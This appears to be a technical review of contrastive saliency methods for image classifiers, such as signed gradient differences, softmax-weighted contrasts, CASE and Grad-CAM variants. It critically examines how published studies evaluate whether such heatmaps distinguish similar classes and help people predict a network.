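A positive score in the difference map can have two meanings. A pixel that scores 3 for husky and 2 for wolf gets a 1, and so does a pixel that scores 0 for husky and −1 for wolf. The first pixel supports both animals, and the second only counts against wolf. Users need the two original maps to tell these cases apart.

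The difference between similar maps is also small, and software that rescales it to full brightness hides this. If two maps have equal length and a cosine of 0.95, their difference is about 0.32 times as long as either map. If SmoothGrad uses separate noisy copies of the input for each class and leaves an independent error of 0.2 times the map's length in each map, the error in the difference is about 0.28, nearly as large as the difference itself. Both maps should therefore use the same noisy copies.

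### Why absolute values break the subtraction

Saliency normally takes absolute values, so subtracting two finished Saliency maps isn't the same as computing Saliency for the difference of the logits. In the earlier three-pixel example, the husky gradient was (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and the wolf gradient was (−0.8, 0.5, 0.1).

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Husky Saliency map minus wolf Saliency map | (0, 0, 0) |
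| Husky gradient minus wolf gradient, signs kept | (1.6, −1, 0) |
| Saliency for the difference of the logits | (1.6, 1, 0) |

The first calculation misses both pixels that separate the classes. The difference between two absolute values is never larger than the absolute value of the difference, so this mistake can only understate the contrast.

Computing Saliency for the difference of the logits finds the two pixels. But it gives the same map for "why husky and not wolf?" as for "why wolf and not husky?", so a user can't tell which animal a brighter pixel would favour. In Captum, setting `abs=False` and subtracting the signed gradients fixes this.

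### Contrasting a class with all the others

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), start from the same problem, that features important for one class may also be important for others. Their method contrasts the target with all other classes at once. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”*, describe it as backpropagation from after the softmax instead of before it. That produces a weighted contrast, which one can also compute in steps:

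1. Leave out the target class and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Average the gradients of the other classes, using these probabilities as weights.
3. Subtract this average from the target's gradient.

The equivalence follows from the gradient of the probability, which one can rewrite as

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (g_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k g_k), with α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

The factor in front changes only the scale. In the photograph with logits of 5, 3 and −2, the weights for a husky explanation are 99.3% for wolf and 0.7% for flute, so the result is almost exactly the husky gradient minus the wolf gradient. For a flute explanation, the weights are 88% for husky and 12% for wolf.

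If the network assigns class c a probability close to 1, the factor p_c (1 − p_c) is close to zero and rounding errors can distort the map. Computing the map for the log-odds of the class, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), instead of the probability avoids this factor. In terms of the logits, the log-odds are z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k), and their gradient is exactly the expression in the last bracket.

Integrated Gradients needs more care because the probabilities change along the path. Near a black baseline the network may spread its probability over many classes, while at the photograph wolf may be the only serious alternative to husky. Integrated Gradients for the husky probability therefore weights the contrasts between classes differently at different points on the path. To contrast husky with the alternatives at the photograph, it is better to compute the logit maps first and then combine them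 using the weights from the photograph.

The weighting, rather than the user, also determines which alternatives matter most. If the network gives 10% to malamute and 1% to wolf, the map mostly shows why the network scored husky above malamute. To compare husky with wolf, the plain difference of their logits is the better choice.

### Removing evidence shared with confusable classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, built a contrastive version of Grad-CAM that chooses the rival classes from the network's past mistakes. For a target class such as *tiger shark*, it works as follows:

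1. On a separate set of pictures, find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's score with respect to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer.
3. Compute the same gradient for the three rival classes and average them.
4. Remove from the target's gradient the part that lies along this average.
5. Multiply what remains by the feature maps, sum over the channels, set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

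The aim is to drop the marine features that a tiger shark shares with a great white shark and keep what is specific to the tiger shark. If γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ the average for the rivals, step 4 computes

γ − (γ · γ̄ / |γ̄|²) γ̄

This is a projection, and it can give a very different result from subtraction. The example below uses invented gradients for two features, fur and markings.

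| Relation to the rivals | Target | Rivals' average | Subtraction | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals respond to fur half as strongly | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rivals respond to fur in the opposite way | (2, 1) | (−2, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |

In both rows, more fur increases the target's lead, but CASE removes fur entirely. In the second row, fur is the strongest evidence separating the target from its rivals. CASE shows evidence that is independent of the rivals' average gradient, and this may not be the evidence that decided between the classes. To explain why the model chose husky and not wolf, it is safer to use the difference between their logits.

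The projection could also leave almost nothing to display if the two gradients were nearly parallel. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no such case, but even their loosest cut-off covered only remainders shorter than 0.01% of the original gradient, so they would not have flagged a map based on 0.1% of it.

### Overlap between the two highest-scoring classes

To test class sensitivity, Williamson and colleagues compared the maps for the network's top two predicted classes on the same picture. They calculated the percentage overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. They sampled 1,000 validation pictures for each network and dataset, keeping only those that the network classified correctly. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. These are the results for networks trained on ImageNet.

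| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| AblationCAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The test included none of the three gradient methods. The six methods tested all combine the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse. In a standard ResNet-50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature map has only 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% of pixels covers the area of about two and a half cells. Two heatmaps that peak in the same cell will therefore overlap heavily. Pixel-level gradient heatmaps could give quite different results, and noise specific to each class would help them pass the test.

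The standard is also lenient, because random maps would share only about 5% of their top pixels. A method with a median overlap of 45% could pass even though most users would find its maps hard to tell apart.

The choice of layer affected the result as much as the choice of method. All six methods passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average. When Williamson and colleagues used the final normalisation layer of the same network, only CASE and ScoreCAM passed.

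Low overlap in this test isn't clearly good if heatmaps should reflect semantic similarity, because the two highest-scoring classes are often related, and related classes should have similar maps. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for *airplane* and *barbell* should differ more than maps for *terrier* and *poodle*, but they didn't compare related pairs with unrelated ones. A method could satisfy that principle and still fail their test, for example with 80% overlap for terrier and poodle and 10% for airplane and barbell. One with 30% overlap for both pairs would pass without reflecting any similarity in meaning.

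CASE could do particularly badly on semantic correspondence because it removes evidence that the target class shares with the classes most easily confused with it. Contrastive maps like CASE's are for users who need to see how similar classes differ, so ordinary maps are the right ones for testing whether similar classes have similar explanations.

Williamson and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. On ResNet it fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG, LayerCAM did significantly better than CASE (0.154 versus 0.132). But this drop doesn't show which other class gained probability, so it only partly tests a contrastive map.

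### Different maps for different questions

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often judge heatmaps without specifying what they want explained. It sorts explanations along two axes, Reference-Frame and Granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise, for one class alone, or contrastive, for one class compared with an alternative. The granularity is either a single class or a group, such as all cars. The paper's main example is a photograph of a sports car.

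| Question | Output to explain | Expected effect of masking the top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Why sports car? | sports car | sports car falls |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | sports car minus convertible | the gap between the two changes |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | sports car minus the sum of the other cars | sports car falls, other cars rise |
| Why car? | sum of all cars | all cars fall |
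| Why car and not truck? | sum of cars minus sum of trucks | cars fall, trucks rise |

The third formula has a flaw if the scores are logits, as they are in the paper's worked version of Grad-CAM. The car group has ten classes, so the formula subtracts nine logits from one. A component s shared by all logits then becomes s − 9s = −8s instead of cancelling. Subtracting the average of the other nine logits would fix this, and comparisons between groups of unequal size need averages for the same reason.

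Splitting a pair of signed maps into their average and half their difference shows both what the classes share and what separates them. For the linear model, the average of the husky and wolf maps is (2, 1.5, 0, −1), and half their difference, husky minus wolf, is (0, 0.5, 0, 0). The average shows the evidence for a husky-like or wolf-like animal in general, and the half-difference shows what separates the two classes. Adding the half-difference to the average gives back the husky map, and subtracting it gives the wolf map.

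### How Integrated Gradients scored

Elisha and colleagues developed a score for each of the last four questions in the table. They blacked out the top 10% to 90% of a map's pixels in steps of 10%, recorded the probabilities and calculated the area under the curve. Each group came from WordNet and had at least five classes. The scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were as follows, where higher is better.

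| Question | Iterated Integrated Attributions | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car, not convertible | 25.07 | 22.64 | 22.10 | 15.91 | 13.48 |
| Sports car, not other cars | 5.38 | 4.52 | 4.40 | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Car | 46.17 | 42.58 | 41.66 | 33.16 | 27.64 |
| Car, not truck | 36.4 | 32.5 | 31.6 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

The row labels name only the type of question, and the experiment covered many other classes. Integrated Gradients also came last on ConvNeXt and on the two other datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Elisha and colleagues attribute this to its scattered maps, which mark many regions that don't distinguish the classes. The comparison didn't include Saliency or Input-times-Gradient. The top method, which applies path integration at several layers of the network, comes from an earlier paper by some of the same authors.

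The four scores measure different quantities, so they support a ranking of the methods better than a comparison between the questions. Elisha and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes. The formula for "why car?" averages the fall in probability over the whole group, and with five or more classes that average can't exceed 20 percentage points. The reported 46.17 must therefore be on some other scale.

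The score for two single classes could be fairly high even for a map that marked only irrelevant background. The score is p_A − p_B after masking the top pixels of a map meant to show why class B should win over class A. In the experiment, A is the network's first choice, so it already leads before masking, and the formula doesn't subtract that lead.

The lowest-scoring methods rank slightly differently on older tests. When Elisha and colleagues measured how quickly masking lowers the probability of the predicted class, Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP on both networks. This is compatible with the new scores because a map can mark pixels that matter to the chosen class without marking those that separate it from a similar class.

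### Whether the maps help people predict the network

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people how a network behaves. Their experiments had 1,150 participants, some of whom they excluded after screening. Each participant studied five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most conditions, a heatmap for each, then guessed the network's predictions for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Participants did this three times, with different pictures each time.

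Each of the three tasks involved two classes. The first used a network that told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow or grass. The second used a network that distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

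| Method | Husky and wolf | Leaves | Kit fox and red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input-times-Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

No method helped with the foxes, including the two others tested, SmoothGrad and occlusion. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for, which matches Rudin's point. The location is enough to reveal that a network relies on the background, but not which ear shape favours which fox.

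To test this idea, they cut out the regions that each method highlighted for the two classes and measured their similarity with a score designed to match human judgements. They report a strong link between high similarity and a lack of benefit, and propose that heatmaps may stop helping above some threshold. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity was 0.292 for husky and wolf, 0.411 for the leaves and 0.388 for the foxes. The leaf regions were therefore more alike than the fox regions, yet the method helped people with the leaves. The link is plausible but a fixed threshold isn't, given that there were only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how much participants already knew.

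Colin and colleagues multiplied the picture by the size of the gradient, which discards its sign, so their result for Input-times-Gradient provides little evidence about the usual signed method. They also tested only maps for single classes, so it is an open question whether a map of the difference between the two fox logits would have helped. Researchers could test this by adding one group of participants to the same procedure.

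*Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a contrastive method significantly increased users' confidence compared with standard heatmaps. However, people can become more confident without getting better at predicting the network's output. In Yin and Neubig's study of a language model, contrast improved people's guesses about the model's output only slightly.

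### Big noses and pointy noses

Knowing where a heatmap highlights helps least in separating two classes that depend on the same small part of a picture. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers that cover 40 facial attributes and differ only in their last-layer weights. In one example face, the maps for *big nose* and *pointy nose* highlighted the same area around the nose, whether they were made with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation.

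The two classifiers nevertheless respond to the nose in opposite ways. To show this, Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a list of numbers and reconstructs it. They changed these numbers step by step to lower the *pointy nose* output, reconstructed the face and gave it to the *big nose* classifier. On average, when the *pointy nose* output fell by 0.6, the *big nose* output rose by about 0.5.

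Cohen and colleagues compared only which areas the maps highlighted, so signed maps might have revealed the opposition. But a contrastive map would still highlight the nose. If the two gradients were exact opposites, subtracting one from the other would double the first. The user would learn that the nose separates the classes, which the names already suggest, but not which shape the network associates with each.

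The reconstructed faces can show that shape because the user sees the nose change. They can also reveal connections that a heatmap centred on the nose doesn't show. Lowering the *pointy nose* output also lowered the *smiling* output, by 0.29 times as much on average, although the two labels were only weakly correlated in the training data. The autoencoder may cause part of this connection if it can't change a nose without changing the mouth.
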